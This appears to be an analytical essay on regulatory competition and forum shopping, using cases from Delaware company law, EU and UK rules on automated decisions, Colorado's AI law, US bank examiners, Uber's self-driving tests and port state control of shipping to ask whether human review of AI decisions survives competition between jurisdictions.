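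A simplified version of this reasoning works for human review. Let s be the strictness of a state's rule. Suppose one more unit of strictness is worth 10 − s to the people it protects and costs s to the people who pay for it, for instance through higher prices. A share a of the benefit and a share b of the cost fall inside the state, and each unit of strictness also drives away business that would have paid τ in tax. The state does best for its own residents when

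a(10 − s) = bs + τ, or s = (10a − τ)/(a + b).

| What the state faces | Strictness it chooses |
|---|---|
| All benefits and costs fall inside the state, and no tax is at stake (a = b = 1, τ = 0) | 5 |
| Departing business takes tax revenue with it (τ = 2) | 4 |
| 40 per cent of the benefit goes to people elsewhere (a = 0.6) | 3.75 |
| Both of these | 2.5 |
| Half of the cost falls on people elsewhere (b = 0.5) | 6.7 |

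The best level for everyone together is 5 in every row, because tax revenue that one state loses goes to another. In the third row, the state chooses a weak rule even though no firm threatens to leave, because its voters get only part of the benefit. A weak rule is therefore poor evidence that states are competing. In the last row, the state is too strict because outsiders pay half the cost.

### Delaware's company law and California's cars

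American lawyers have had a version of this argument since the 1970s. A US company can incorporate in any state, wherever it does business, and that state's law then governs its managers' duties to shareholders. Delaware has attracted more than half of the country's public companies and earns large fees from them. In *Federalism and Corporate Law* (1974), William Cary, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, argued that Delaware had won this business by favouring managers, who largely decide where to incorporate, and that other states had weakened their own rules in response. He wanted federal minimum standards to stop this.

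Roberta Romano disagreed with Cary in *Law as a Product* (1985). If Delaware's law let managers cheat shareholders, investors would pay less for the shares, and managers would find it harder to raise money. Romano found that share prices tended to rise when companies announced that they would reincorporate in another state, which is hard to reconcile with Cary's account. Delaware's dependence on fees also reassures companies, because the state would lose a lot of revenue if its law deteriorated and they left. Share prices are an imperfect test, since companies often reincorporate as part of a larger plan that investors like.

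Whether Cary or Romano is right depends on whether the people a bad law would harm can impose a financial penalty for it. Shareholders can, by paying less for the shares, but borrowers can't. If a bank saves money by dropping human review and a few hundred people wrongly lose their loans, its share price may well rise. Cary's pessimism is therefore the better guide to rules on human review, even if Romano is right about company law.

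Strict rules can also spread. David Vogel (1995), in *Trading Up*, called this the California effect, after the state's limits on car exhaust. Federal law let California set tighter limits than the rest of the country, and later let other states adopt them. Carmakers built cleaner cars rather than give up such a large market. They then had less reason to oppose the same limits elsewhere, and some reason to want them, because the limits would burden rivals that had not yet adapted. Vogel found similar behaviour among German carmakers, which already built cars to American limits and had less to fear from stricter European ones.

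California could do this because its limits covered every car sold there, wherever it was built. A rule requiring human review can work the same way if it protects every borrower in a state, whichever bank lends to them. But a carmaker that wants to sell dirtier cars elsewhere has to design and build two versions, while a bank only has to change a software setting so that an officer reviews refusals in one state but not in the next. Strict review rules may therefore hold where they apply without spreading much further.

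These arguments imply that competition tends to pull rules down when:

- firms can move the regulated activity without losing the customers;
- the people at risk can't see that their protection has become weaker, or can't do anything about it;
- the government relies on revenue from firms that might leave.

Competition between jurisdictions tends to make rules stricter when a large market requires sellers to follow a strict rule and running two versions costs more than following that rule everywhere.

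### What environmental regulators actually did

Environmental enforcement is the best-studied case. Researchers usually estimate how much one state changes its enforcement when its competitors change theirs. Suppose each of two states matches half of any change the other makes. If one cuts inspections by 10 for reasons of its own, the other cuts by 5, the first cuts by another 2.5, and so on, until their total cuts level off at 13.3 and 6.7. Competition enlarges the original cut, but the cuts level off well before enforcement disappears unless states match each other at least one for one.

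A state that moves its rules in the same direction as its competitors isn't necessarily in a race to the bottom either, because it would also tighten its rules when they tightened theirs. In a race to the bottom, a state relaxes its rules when they are stricter than its competitors' but doesn't tighten them when they are laxer.

David Konisky applied this test in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement* (2007), using data on how US states enforced federal air, water and hazardous waste laws between 1985 and 2000. States did respond to enforcement in the states they competed with for investment, but their responses didn't follow the lopsided pattern. Matthew Potoski's *Clean Air Federalism* (2001) found that many states had gone beyond the federal minimum standards for clean air.

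Two other studies point in opposite directions. Neal Woods's *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation* (2006) found the lopsided pattern in surface-mining rules, with states easing enforcement when they were stricter than their competitors. Per Fredriksson and Daniel Millimet's *Strategic Interaction and the Determination of Environmental Policy across U.S. States* (2002) found something closer to Vogel's effect. States raised their standards when neighbours that were already strict improved theirs, but changes in lax neighbours had no effect. Mining may differ because coal from one state competes almost directly on price with coal from the next.

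These results count against the idea that competition always ruins regulation, but their relevance to AI is limited. All of the states had to meet federal minimum standards, and a federal agency could intervene if a state's programme fell too far short. Potoski's states chose how far to exceed a minimum set by Congress. American states have no comparable federal minimum for human review of automated decisions. Enforcement counts are also ambiguous, because a state may issue fewer penalties when its firms are behaving better.

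### Europe's right to a human decision

European countries do share a minimum standard under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, which can include being refused a loan. The right does not apply if the automated decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

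The word "solely" weakens the rule, since a bank might escape it by having an officer sign each refusal. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

Britain inherited Article 22 and kept it after leaving the EU. In 2021 a government taskforce on growth recommended abolishing it, but Parliament relaxed it instead in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now make significant decisions automatically on most of the law's ordinary grounds, and the old restriction survives mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Organisations must tell people about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. Under the Act, a decision counts as solely automated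 unless a person was meaningfully involved, so a quick signature shouldn't be enough to avoid these duties.

Britain is the clearest example here of a government loosening such a rule to gain an economic advantage, because its ministers presented the freedom to depart from EU law as a benefit of Brexit. The EU still had some influence over how far they went, because British firms can receive personal data freely from the EU only while the European Commission considers British data protection adequate. The Commission renewed that finding in December 2025, after the change to Article 22, so this restraint evidently left room for a good deal of loosening.

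By then the Commission had proposed to loosen Article 22 itself in its Digital Omnibus of November 2025, a package of amendments to several digital laws. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) records that the proposal replaced the right with a statement that a significant decision may be based solely on automated processing in the three permitted cases and no others. The proposal added that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

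The addition matters more than the reordering. Data protection authorities have read "necessary" narrowly, so a bank whose officers can decide loan applications themselves would struggle to rely on the contract exception. The proposal would let the bank rely on it anyway. Applicants would keep the right to ask for human intervention afterwards.

European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, argues in *Beyond Simplification* that the Commission's proposal turns a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. It warns that automated decisions could become the default in employment and credit, with human intervention reduced to a formality. The Commission's stated reason for the change was legal certainty. The accompanying recital does include one limit, which is that an organisation choosing between equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive.

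Member governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, at first resisted the change to Article 22 and dropped it from their February 2026 draft, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Part of it returned in April. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) explains that the new compromise kept the structure of a prohibition with limited exceptions, as several governments had demanded. But a recital, which guides courts in interpreting a law, now stated that an automated decision can count as necessary even if it could be made another way.

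The June draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), kept this compromise. The Council formally restored people's right not to face a solely automated decision but accepted much of the practical change. Under the draft, a bank could more easily argue that its automated refusals fall under the contract exception.

Ambassadors failed to agree on a text on 7 October 2026 but reached agreement on 21 October. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that the late changes included stronger protection for trade secrets, on which Germany had insisted, and a future report on whether small companies' obligations are proportionate. Neither Rijo nor White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, mentions a change to Article 22, so the June draft is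 the best guide to the Council's position on it, though the October wording could differ.

None of this is law yet. The Council can't start negotiating until the European Parliament has its own position, which it did not have in late October. Its members had proposed more than 1,000 amendments, and the privacy group noyb rated 248 of the centre-right European People's Party's amendments as weakening privacy.

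### Postponing the AI Act's oversight duties

The EU changed its AI Act much faster. Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight of systems that assess creditworthiness, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A separate omnibus for AI postponed these to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* dates the proposal to 19 November 2025 and its entry into force to 27 July 2026, 250 days later and six days before the original August deadline.

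The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) describes the changes as helping companies while keeping the law's main provisions. This is fair to the wording, but people still lose up to 16 months of protection because of the delay. If METR's estimate of AI progress holds, the length of tasks agents can complete would grow about 13-fold over 16 months.

Another reason to wait was that European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply. A duty that nobody knows how to meet may produce more paperwork than oversight. This part of the delay would probably have happened even without foreign competition.

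The two omnibuses could also interact. If the relaxed Article 22 becomes law before December 2027, a bank will for a while be able to automate refusals more easily, with no oversight duty under the AI Act. Governments negotiated the two changes separately, so each could look modest on its own.

### What Colorado dropped and what it kept

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States in May 2024. It required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Users also had to run risk-management programmes, carry out impact assessments, and let people appeal adverse decisions, with human review where technically feasible. The legislature postponed the law in 2025 and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect.

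Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* describes SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a court delays it. The new law drops the old one's risk programmes, impact assessments and duty of care. Companies must instead tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain it and the system's role in it. The person can then have wrong data corrected and ask for meaningful human review.

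This is stronger than Article 22 in two respects. It applies when a system influences a decision, even if a person formally makes it. It also defines meaningful review: the reviewer must be trained, have the authority to override the decision, and consider the relevant evidence and enough information about how the system works, and may not simply defer to its output. The definition covers the information and authority that effective review requires, but not the time or the incentive.

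The law also has large gaps. Insurers that follow Colorado's existing rules on algorithms generally count as compliant, and most healthcare organisations are exempt from nearly all of it. It doesn't cover fraud prevention or identity checks either. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement begins.

Its most important qualification is that companies owe human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If AI gets cheaper and faster while reviewers cost the same, a company can more easily argue that review is no longer commercially reasonable, particularly if its rivals have stopped offering it. The attorney general and the courts may reject that argument, but the wording lets competitive pressure weaken the duty without a vote in any legislature.

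### Review of every refusal and review on request

The four changes have a good deal in common.

| Rule | What governments loosened | Human review that remains | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22 in Britain | General restriction on solely automated decisions | On request, after the decision | Law since 2025 |
| Article 22 in the EU | Test of when automation is necessary for a contract | On request, after the decision | Awaiting Parliament's position |
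| EU AI Act | Start date of oversight duties | Same duties, 12 to 16 months later | In force since July 2026 |
| Colorado | Risk programmes, impact assessments and duty of care | On request, after an adverse decision, if commercially reasonable | Applies from January 2027 |

Except in the AI Act, the remaining protection is a right to request human review after an automated decision. This costs companies much less than reviewing every decision, but it helps far fewer people. Suppose a bank's system wrongly refuses 500 people a year, and the bank's officers catch half of the errors they see. If officers review every refusal, they correct 250 errors. If people have to request a review, and do so as often as patients and doctors appealed Medicare Advantage denials (11.7 per cent), officers see about 59 of the 500 cases and correct about 29.

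Officers with fewer files could spend longer on each. But even if they caught 90 per cent of the errors in those files, they would correct only 53. The gap would narrow if people with good cases were more likely to ask for a review, or if more people knew that they could. Colorado's notices should make more people aware of this. If the law covered her loan, the plumber would at least learn that a system had influenced the decision to refuse it, and how to challenge that decision.

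### How much of this was competition

The EU openly justifies its omnibus on competitive grounds. The June draft gives improving EU competitiveness as a main aim, and the Irish minister who announced the October agreement said it would cut compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation, as White reports. This explains why governments were looking for rules to relax, but not so well why they chose Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026) lists 17 ways its compromise simplifies the GDPR and its cookie rules, and the change to automated decisions isn't among them. If governments had thought this change would attract investment, they would probably have advertised it.

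The EU proposal also came five months after Britain's Act, as one would expect in a race, but the timing alone is weak evidence that the EU was responding to Britain. In its recital, the Commission justifies the change on grounds of legal certainty and doesn't mention Britain.

Among lobby groups, EDRi urged governments to reject any reopening of Article 22, while the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the Council was retreating from simplification. Many governments were unhappy that the Commission had not assessed the proposal's impact, and the April compromise drew on an opinion from the EU's data protection authorities. Several bodies with different interests made the Commission's change smaller, which is an example of mutual checking.

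Poor drafting may well be the original reason Colorado repealed its 2024 AI law. Governor Jared Polis said when he signed it that it created a "complex compliance regime" and needed amending. That was long before the attorney general agreed to hold off enforcement because Elon Musk's company x.AI had sued, and before President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws. Industry pushback, the lawsuit and federal pressure then made repeal more attractive. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that the new law passed both houses by overwhelming majorities, which indicates that few legislators wanted to defend the old one.

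The exemptions offer a rough test of whether Colorado feared that firms would leave. If it did, the firms that can leave most easily should have got the best terms. But the law exempts most hospitals, which can't take their patients to another state. Overlap with existing health rules and effective lobbying explain this better than mobility does. Colorado also wasn't responding to a rival that had just weakened a similar law, because no other state had one as broad. Its rules were stricter than its competitors', and it loosened them towards theirs, which is one half of the lopsided pattern in Konisky's test.

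Lobbying and competition are hard to separate completely, because a company's threat to invest elsewhere is more persuasive if the company really could do so. Researchers could partly separate them by comparing companies that can move with companies that can't, and by checking whether legislators in other states cite Colorado's retreat when they weaken their own bills.

In the same month, by contrast, Illinois's legislature passed a requirement for yearly audits of frontier developers. The difference fits the formula for s. Colorado's first law imposed costs on employers, lenders and schools across the state, so b was high. Illinois's law applies to a handful of very large developers based mostly elsewhere, so b was low and strict rules placed little burden on local voters. California fits this explanation less well, since it was the first to regulate frontier developers even though many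 are based there, but its law left out the audits.

If that explanation is right, human review of everyday decisions is more politically vulnerable than frontier safety, because local businesses pay for it and the people it protects rarely know they need it. A federal or European minimum standard can preserve it, but such a standard is also slow to correct. The EU postponed its oversight duties in 250 days, whereas eleven months after the Commission proposed the change to Article 22, Parliament had still not taken a position. If a relaxed Article 22 harmed borrowers, the Commission would have to propose restoring it, and the same governments and Parliament would have to agree.

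## How firms choose their regulator, and what limits the choice

A government's rules on human review can lose much of their effect if firms move out of its reach, even if the rules stay the same. Lawyers call this forum shopping, choosing the jurisdiction or regulator whose rules suit one best. It can encourage legislatures to weaken their rules to attract firms, but it can also happen without any change in the law, because a laxer jurisdiction or regulator may already exist.

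Suppose a lender's regulator requires an officer to review every loan refusal, and a neighbouring country has no such rule. Moving there would save the lender €3 million a year in officers' time and cost €1 million a year in new offices and lawyers. Without review, its mistakes would do €5 million of harm a year, €1 million of it in the new country. The lender pays €2 million a year in fees to whichever regulator supervises it.

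| Who is affected | Gain or loss per year (€ million) |
|---|---|
| The lender | 3 − 1 = +2 |
| The new country | 2 − 1 = +1 |
| The old regulator | −2 |
| People outside the new country | −4 |

Together they lose €3 million a year. But only the lender and the new country have to agree to the move, and both gain from it. Four conditions make this possible, and changing any one of them could stop the move:

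- **The rules differ.** If the new country adopted a minimum standard that cut the saving below €1 million, the lender would stay.
- **Moving is cheap.** The lender would also stay if moving cost more than €3 million a year.
- **The regulator gains from attracting firms.** If all fees went into a common pool, the new country would lose €1 million a year by accepting the lender.
- **The harm falls partly elsewhere.** If more than 40 per cent of it fell in the new country, that country would lose more than it collected in fees.

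Market-access control lets the lender move but reduces what it saves by doing so. If 80 per cent of its borrowers live in places that apply their own review rule to everyone who lends there, the lender saves only €0.6 million by moving, which is less than the move costs.

### How two examiners rate the same bank

American banks have an unusually wide choice of regulator. A bank with a national charter answers to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). A bank with a state charter answers to that state's banking department and to one of two federal agencies, the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Banks can also switch charters, as JPMorgan Chase did when it moved its lead bank from a national charter to a state one and back between 1996 and 2010.

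This choice makes it hard to tell how lenient a regulator is. If many of its banks fail, it may be a poor supervisor, or it may attract risky banks. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoids this problem by using a rotation that followed a 1994 law, in which federal and state examiners alternate at many healthy state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. A bank can't choose who examines it next, and there is no reason for it to be in worse shape when the federal examiners arrive.

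Examiners rate each bank from 1 (sound) to 5 (in severe trouble). Between 1996 and 2010, federal examiners made 62 per cent of the downgrades and state examiners 38 per cent. For downgrades to 3 or worse, the federal share was 69 per cent. State examiners made 55 per cent of the upgrades, so they partly reversed the federal downgrades. The gap was widest in the rating for management, where examiners have the most discretion.

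Banks also reported more bad loans, held more capital and made less profit under federal examiners, but their lending did not grow more slowly. Some began adjusting their accounts two quarters before the federal examiners were due, so the difference in strictness is probably larger than the ratings suggest.

State examiners were especially lenient where local unemployment was high and where their departments lacked money and trained staff. Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the idea that examiners were lenient because they hoped to get jobs at the banks. Officials can therefore be lenient without being corrupt, because they may worry that strictness would hurt local borrowers and employers.

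Leniency was also associated with later trouble. A bank was 40 per cent more likely to become a "problem bank", with a rating of 4 or 5, if the past gap between its federal and state ratings was one standard deviation larger. States with more lenient examiners had more bank failures too. The researchers caution that these links don't prove cause and effect, because lenient examiners were not assigned to states at random.

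The study measures what a bank might gain by shopping for a regulator, not how many banks do it. Changes of charter and location were fairly rare in the sample, but banks' decisions to enter a state or relocate there were related to how lenient the state's examiners were compared with federal ones. State and federal examiners applied the same rules, so giving every jurisdiction identically worded rules would not be enough to stop firms from shopping for a regulator.

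The results also suggest that mutual checking offers less protection when a second supervisor replaces the stricter one half the time. Federal and state examiners used to both inspect these banks in each cycle. Once the examiners began to alternate, the banks' ratings improved compared with those of similar banks outside the system, and the banks reported fewer bad loans.

### Countrywide's change of regulator

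Countrywide, then the biggest mortgage lender in the United States, asked to change regulators in late 2006. It said it wanted to deal with one regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), instead of two, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Countrywide seeks to become savings bank* (2006). National banks also had to meet stricter capital guidelines than savings banks. The OTS approved the switch, which took effect on 12 March 2007. In National Mortgage News' *Countrywide Thrift Conversion OK'd*, chief executive Angelo Mozilo says the switch "aligns the regulatory supervision of the company with our strategic objectives".

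According to Agarwal and colleagues' summary, the official inquiry into the financial crisis found that Countrywide changed regulators to escape scrutiny. The OCC had been looking more closely at its property appraisals, and the Federal Reserve had criticised option adjustable-rate mortgages, which let borrowers pay so little each month that their debt could grow.

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) advertised itself to banks. In its *Annual Report 2007* (2007), its director describes attending banking conferences with a new information booth and talking to executives about the value of the OTS charter. *Neglect and Inaction*, a report by the Center for Responsible Lending, an advocacy group, argues that the OTS and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency both depended on fees from the banks they supervised, and hesitated to do anything that might make a bank leave. If so, the option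 of leaving could have made supervision more lenient even for banks that never left.

Countrywide's case is good evidence that a large firm will change regulators to escape scrutiny, but weaker evidence that the change caused its downfall. It had made many of its worst loans before it switched in March 2007. Congress later abolished the OTS, partly because many people blamed its lax supervision for the failures of Countrywide, Washington Mutual and IndyMac. The OCC took over many of the OTS's powers in July 2011, which left lenders with one fewer regulator to choose from.

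### Uber's move to Arizona

In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco without the testing permit California required. It argued that it didn't need one, because a person in each car monitored the system constantly. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) disagreed and revoked the cars' registrations a week later. Uber then trucked the cars to Arizona, whose governor publicly welcomed them.

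Arizona required much less than California. Developers could test cars there without applying, provided that someone inside or outside the car could direct its movement if necessary. California required developers to give their operators special training, test the cars under controlled conditions first, and report crashes and every time the automated system disengaged.

At first, two Uber employees rode in each test car. One watched the road while the other recorded how the system behaved. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to one person. It had installed a tablet that made recording simpler, and it wanted to run more cars. On 18 March 2018, one of the test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe (KPBS 2019).

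The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, it could no longer avoid her, and Uber had designed it to leave emergency braking to the operator in that situation. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in automatic braking to prevent the two systems' radars from interfering with each other.

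The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the crash. She had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause but also blamed Uber for poor oversight of its operators. Uber filmed them but rarely checked the recordings. The NTSB also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as a contributing factor.

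Removing the second person fit the pattern of firms weakening review for reasonable-sounding purposes before anything goes wrong. It also gave the remaining operator more to do, including using the tablet, which required looking away from the road. The NTSB notes that people get worse at spotting an automated system's failures as those failures become rarer.

Uber's move from California shows how easily a company can take its tests elsewhere, but nobody can know whether Herzberg would have lived if Uber had stayed. California's rules for testing with an operator on board didn't require a second one either, so Uber could probably have dropped its second operator there too. The rules also weren't prohibitive, since Uber obtained a Californian permit in March 2017, and 62 developers held one by January 2019.

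The case also shows that a government may give too little weight to a risk even when its own residents bear it. Uber's Tempe centre employed 254 vehicle operators, and their jobs were much easier to see than the small chance that a car would kill a pedestrian.

Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash. But when the NTSB finished its report in November 2019, other developers could still test there as Uber had. Pennsylvania, where Uber also tested, responded to the crash with new guidance, asking companies to use a second operator at speeds above 25 miles an hour or give a single operator extra training. Uber resumed testing there with two people in each car, even though it stayed at or below that speed. Pennsylvania's permits were voluntary, yet all six companies testing in the state applied for one, apparently because they valued the state's approval.

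### Why Waymo stopped in other states too

Eight years later, California restricted another self-driving company, and this time the effects spread well beyond the state. On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars entered a closed construction area on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the DMV called the company's driverless freeway service an imminent hazard and banned it.

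Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, but kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Potter points out in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV's authority ends at the state line. California had made Waymo put people back in the driver's seat on the state's freeways, and Waymo did the same in other places where no regulator had asked it to.

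Uber could move to Arizona because its tests didn't depend on having customers in California. Waymo sells rides, and it can't keep its freeway customers in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area by moving to Phoenix. To get them back, it has to show California's DMV that its cars reliably detect construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo would also have found it awkward to defend a different policy for each state, since its cars presumably had much the same fault in all of them.

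But California's order may not have been the only reason for the wider pause. Waymo had already paused freeway rides nationwide in May after similar incidents, and it filed a federal recall report in June. It gradually resumed the rides from late July, and its cars kept entering construction zones. Even without the DMV's order, Waymo might have stopped elsewhere because it feared a serious crash, a lawsuit or another recall.

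The order could also lead to more injuries if some Waymo passengers now drive themselves. According to Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Waymo calculates that its cars have had 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. However, Waymo began offering freeway trips to passengers in California only in November 2025, so the average may not reflect how safe driverless cars are in freeway construction zones. Bryan Reimer, an automated-vehicle researcher at MIT, also told Sataua that the software has kept changing, which makes Waymo's past record an uncertain guide to the safety of today's cars.

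### How ports limit the choice of flag

Shipping has dealt with forum shopping for longer than almost any other industry. Every merchant ship has to register with a country, which has the main responsibility for its safety. Some countries, such as Panama and Liberia, accept ships from owners anywhere, and critics call their flags "flags of convenience". An owner can change flag by filing some paperwork and paying the new country a fee. If the ship sinks, the oil usually reaches the coast of a different country from the one that collected the fee. In 1978 the tanker *Amoco Cadiz*, which flew the Liberian flag, ran aground off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil.

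European governments had no authority over Liberia's ship register, but they controlled their own ports. In January 1982, the maritime authorities of 14 countries signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control. They agreed to inspect foreign ships against international safety conventions and to detain dangerous ones until the owners fixed them. Ships registered in countries that had not ratified a convention would get no more favourable treatment than the rest.

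Acting together mattered because ports also compete. If Rotterdam alone had inspected strictly, some owners would have unloaded in Antwerp. Under a common standard, an owner could avoid strict inspection only by giving up most ports in western Europe.

At first, each country aimed to inspect a quarter of the foreign ships that called at its ports. Since 2011, the members have tried to inspect every ship over time, and risky ones more often. They judge risk by the ship's age and type, its past inspections, and the records of its flag state, its operator and the private body that certified it. A high-risk ship is due for inspection about every six months, and a low-risk one every two to three years.

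The members also publish white, grey and black lists of flags, based on three years of inspections. The method has used a detention rate of 7 per cent as its yardstick, with an allowance for chance. For a flag with N inspections, the limits are

0.07N ± (0.5 + 1.645√(N × 0.07 × 0.93)).

A flag with more detentions than the upper limit goes on the black list, and one with fewer than the lower limit goes on the white list. With 100 inspections, the limits are about 11.7 and 2.3, so a flag goes on the black list with 12 or more detentions, the grey list with 3 to 11, and the white list with two or fewer. The allowance stops a small register from landing on the black list because of one or two unlucky inspections.

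Owners still shop for flags, but the lists reduce what a register gains by being lax. Ships under a poorly performing flag face more inspections and delays, and members can ban ships they detain repeatedly. Careful owners therefore have a reason to avoid such a flag, and a register can attract business by keeping its record clean. Liberia and the Marshall Islands, two of the largest open registers, have both made the white list.

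Detentions rose steeply in the early 1990s, when inspectors became stricter, and reached about 11 per cent of inspections in 1995. The rate was still between 9 and 10 per cent in 2000, but fell to about 3 per cent by 2010 and was about 4 per cent in 2022 and 2023. This lasting improvement is encouraging because inspectors concentrated more on risky ships after 2011, which should have pushed the rate up.

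Port inspections don't explain all of the improvement. Over the same period, governments also agreed on new international rules for safety management and double-hulled tankers, and owners scrapped many old ships. Some substandard ships may have gone to ports elsewhere. The "shadow fleet" of ageing tankers that carries sanctioned Russian oil often passes European coasts without calling at a port that would inspect it.

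### Foreign AI in the European market

The EU's AI Act uses the same kind of control. It applies to companies that put AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. It can also apply if a company runs a system abroad but someone uses the output in the EU. If the plumber lived in France, a lender couldn't escape the Act by scoring her application on a computer in another country. However, the oversight duties for credit scoring don't start until December 2027.

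Italy tried market-access control on AI before the Act existed. In March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there. About four weeks later, OpenAI restored the service with an age check, clearer information and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training. These changes were cheap compared with the value of the market, so the case doesn't show whether a company would accept a costly duty such as checking millions of decisions.

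Companies may also try to choose among regulators inside the EU. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country of a company's main European base leads cross-border cases, and many American technology companies have that base in Ireland. Other countries' authorities can challenge the lead authority's decisions. In December 2020 the Irish authority proposed to fine WhatsApp no more than €50 million, but the other authorities' objections led to a fine of €225 million in September 2021. Under the AI Act, the European Commission supervises general-purpose models, so a developer couldn't get a more lenient supervisor for them by moving to another member state.

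Human review is harder to inspect than a ship's lifeboats, because examining a credit model reveals little about whether anyone reads the files. A regulator would need the reviewers' logs, the time they spent on each case and their results on test cases with known errors. Regulators in several markets could share this evidence and inspect a company more often if its home regulator kept approving systems that failed elsewhere. Choosing a lax home regulator would then put a company at a disadvantage.

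### AI that stays inside the company

Controlling market access gives regulators much less power over AI that a company doesn't sell. The recitals of the EU AI Act don't count a model as placed on the market if its developer uses it purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The Act also exempts some research. A company in San Francisco that uses an unreleased model to design its next one could therefore fall outside the Act, even though the model could still cause harm in Europe.

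The EU has some indirect influence if the developer later wants to sell a product built this way in Europe, because the EU can then ask how the developer assessed and controlled the risks. But by then the developer has used the model internally, perhaps for months. A developer that earns enough elsewhere can also choose not to sell in Europe.

For internal use, the most useful centres are therefore those where the company and its staff are based. California already requires large frontier developers to send regular summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use. Moving a laboratory is harder than moving test cars, because its researchers have homes and families, and large data centres take years to build. But a company can leave its researchers where they are and rent computing power in another country, so a rule would be much harder to avoid if it covered the company wherever it ran its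 models than if it applied only to local data centres.

### When a market wants the product more than the rule

Market-access control also depends on whether a government is willing to exclude a company. A company complies if its yearly profit in the market is greater than the cost of following the rule there. Otherwise it leaves, and the government gains by keeping the rule only if the harm the rule prevents is greater than what the market loses without the product.

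Suppose an AI product is worth €50 billion a year to European users, and an EU rule prevents €8 billion of harm a year from it. If the company can't profitably comply and no one else sells anything similar, excluding the product costs the EU €50 billion to avoid €8 billion of harm, so the EU will be tempted to relax the rule. If a rival that does comply offers a product worth €45 billion, the EU loses only €5 billion by switching, which is less than the harm it avoids, so it can keep the rule.

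Better AI could therefore weaken or strengthen the EU's position. Users would lose more if a company left, but the company would also earn more from the market, though the cost of human review may rise too. A government rarely knows a company's costs, so it may give in to a threat to leave that the company would never have carried out.

Competition between AI companies usually makes safeguards harder to keep, but it can help here because a government with several good suppliers can do without one of them. At least one supplier must still be willing to comply. If every leading company refuses the same duty, or if European firms fear falling behind foreign rivals that use the excluded product, the government again has more to lose when a company withdraws, and it has to decide how much the protection is worth.

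## Gaps between centres, and the case for a single authority

Even when governments are willing to pay for protection, harm can slip through the gaps between them. A coordination gap is a harm or activity that no centre covers, or that several cover with responses that don't fit together. Suppose the system that scored the plumber's application came from a software company that sells it to forty banks. A gap could then open in three ways:

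- **Nobody is responsible.** The banking supervisor can inspect banks but not their suppliers, and no other body has authority over the software company.
- **Several bodies are responsible, and each waits for the others.** The banking supervisor, the data protection authority and a consumer agency could all investigate, but an investigation is expensive and each hopes that another will pay for it.
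- **They all act, but their actions clash.** The data protection authority orders the company to delete old loan files, which the banking supervisor needs to find out who was wrongly refused.

Adding centres makes it less likely that nobody is responsible, but it can make waiting worse. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma, which the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described in 1985. Suppose each of n regulators gains v if anybody investigates, and any regulator that does so pays c, which is less than v. If they decide without consulting one another and all follow the same strategy, the chance that nobody investigates is

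(c/v)^(n/(n − 1)).

A regulator on its own would always investigate, because v is greater than c. With c/v = 0.2, the chance that nobody investigates is 4 per cent for two regulators, 12 per cent for four and 17 per cent for ten. This is fairly easy to fix, since the regulators can agree in advance who goes first and who steps in if that body misses a deadline. Clashes are harder to fix, because every centre may be doing its own job well.

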